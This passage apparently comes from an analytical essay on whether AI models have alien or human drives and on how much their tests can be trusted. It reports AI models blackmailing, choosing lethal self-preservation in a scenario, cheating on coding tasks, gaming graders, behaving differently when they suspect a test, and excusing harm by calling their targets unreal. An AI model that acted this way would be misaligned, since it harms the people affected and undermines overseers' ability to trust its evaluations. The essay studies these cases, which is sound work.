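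It is less clear what the developers fixed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models also behaved better when researchers repeated the AISI test, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

That awareness can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Mythos 5's reasoning looks more like an excuse than an honest mistake, because it so reliably permitted what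 the model was about to do anyway.

### Alien drives or human drives?

In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour, which Barnett and colleagues reproduce in their critique:

- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
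- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced violently antisemitic messages.
- ChatGPT flattered users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one would expect this if AIs have alien drives, which "only mostly coincide with helpfulness", but not if making AIs nice were easy. Barnett and colleagues answer that everything on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list is better evidence for human drives than for alien ones, and that if people could accept superintelligent humans, they should accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals.

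The labels "human" and "alien" don't rule out much, because people have done almost every harmful thing a chatbot could do, and nearly any departure from helpfulness can count as alien. Behaviour that is strange by human standards would be a better test, and there are small examples. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Few people would respond that way, but the case was selected because it was striking, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

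Whether an AI is labelled "human-like" also matters less than it seems. A human-like mind may be easier to understand, but an AI with Hitler's drives and superhuman abilities would be a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues' stronger point is that these incidents are rare, as antisemitic tirades are among people. But their rarity is only limited reassurance if a single powerful AI could do irreversible harm, which Barnett and colleagues doubt.

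They also deny that strange behaviour under jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) reveals much about future systems, because they see no reason to think that a superintelligent AI will face mostly inputs chosen to confuse it. This is a fair objection to extreme prompts, but even without an adversary, a powerful AI could create unfamiliar situations for itself by changing the world, as people did when they invented contraception.

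Barnett and colleagues' main objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour as support, but when a model behaves well, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers have repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Poisoning is one of many possible motives, but the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

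A colleague who shares food is unlikely to be a poisoner, largely because of the base rate. Enormous numbers of people have shared food with colleagues, and hardly any meant to poison them. There is no similar record of motives for AI. AI systems, unlike the colleague, have also been rewarded for months for appearing to have good motives.

Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat failures as stronger evidence than successes, but they can't treat successes as no evidence at all. Suppose that a model with dangerous goals has a 5% chance of visibly misbehaving in a given test, and a model with good goals has a 0.5% chance. Misbehaviour would then favour dangerous goals by

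5 / 0.5 = 10

to 1. A clean result would favour good goals by only

99.5 / 95 ≈ 1.05

to 1. But clean results accumulate, and 50 independent ones would favour good goals by about 10 to 1, enough to cancel one failure. Anyone who counts the six incidents in favour of the theory has to count the millions of uneventful conversations against it, at a much lower weight. They deserve even less weight to the extent that they resemble one another, or that a dangerous model would behave well on purpose.

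### What each side predicted

A theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards. The general idea of inner misalignment has done reasonably well by this standard. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical agent that learns to reach red things instead of doors. By 2022 other researchers had trained agents to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and found that the agents had learned to run to the right instead.

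The theory of alien drives has a weaker record. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had been writing about alignment since long before language models, foresaw neither these models nor how easy it would be to make them act friendly. They also think the theory would most naturally predict that AIs plot against people, which users rarely if ever see. The second complaint is less fair, because in item 15 of his essay Yudkowsky expects the mismatch to appear late, which is compatible with weak systems mostly behaving well. But then he can't claim to have predicted the bad behaviour of weak systems unless he also says how much of it he expected.

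The theory of human drives has the same fault, because Barnett and colleagues proposed it in November 2025 to explain six incidents that had already happened. They did write that developers make models safer by noticing problems and patching them, a year before the fall from 39% to 3.1%. They also named flattery and reward hacking, which both had clear precedents, as the kinds of future risk to take most seriously. The AISI incident fits that description less well, although the model was trying, in part, to cheat at a test.

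Experiments showed that training a model on insecure code can make it deceptive, and that a prompt excusing cheating can largely prevent the damage. Neither theory obviously implied these results, which are more specific than anything either side had derived from evolution or the history of technology.

### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Sceptics in the 2023 forecasting collaboration said that real demonstrations would change their minds, so it matters what a demonstration in one model implies about the next. Developers already draw inferences from one model to another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour, partly because of the company's experience with earlier models. This is an outside view, with earlier models as the reference class. The report acknowledges that this reasoning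 is limited because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

Earlier models are a good reference class for future AI systems if the training method mainly determines a system's goals, because future systems will probably share much of that method. They are a worse one if gaining power is what exposes a mismatch between a system's goals and its training, because no AI has yet had enough power to remake the conditions that shaped it. Humans have partly gone through that change, but a very different process produced them. Experiments on trained models have corrected beliefs about the training process, but they can't show what happens after an AI gains that much power.

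Even among trained models, predicting one from another is unreliable, because tendencies can shift a great deal between one model and the next. A forecaster who expected Mythos 5.2 to behave like Mythos 5 would have been too pessimistic by a factor of more than 12. The effects of training on insecure code range from severe to slight, depending on the model, and o3 and Olmo 3 gave opposite results on graders.

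Stronger models also make the evidence itself harder to read. For UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results describe mainly how it behaves under suspicion. Suppose that the 96% also applied to Anthropic's test with weak barriers, and that all the misbehaviour there occurred in the other 4% of cases. The rate of misbehaviour among unsuspecting cases would then be

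3.1% / 4% ≈ 78%

This is an upper limit that combines two different tests, and the true figure could be far lower. Misbehaviour might be equally common whether or not a model suspects it is being tested. It might even be more common when the model is suspicious, as with a model that persuades itself that its targets are simulated. A measured rate of 3.1% is consistent with all of these possibilities.

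Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts an audit record only if the model's internal activity suggests that it suspected a test and that the suspicion affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the company's audit records for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how far to trust the good results.

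A controlled experiment shows that the worry is realistic. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on a mix of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on standard tests whatever the proportion of insecure code. When the prompt presented the conversation as a coding task, it gave misaligned answers, and more of them when the proportion was higher. Prompts that resembled its training were enough to produce these answers, and the standard tests included none, so the model could pass them without planning to deceive anyone.

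Mowshowitz, in his review *Claude Mythos*, expected that a model as capable as the first Mythos would look aligned whether or not it was, since it had the incentive and the ability to do so. If he is right, good test results become weaker evidence of alignment as models improve, though bad results remain as informative as before. The method that Højmark and colleagues used partly avoids this problem, because it changes what a model believes about its grader before the test begins and doesn't depend on the model failing to notice the test. But they also found models treating a question about graders as a trap and choosing the answer that looked better. Each new generation of models is a better reference class because it is closer to the systems that people fear, but it is also better at recognising when it is being studied.
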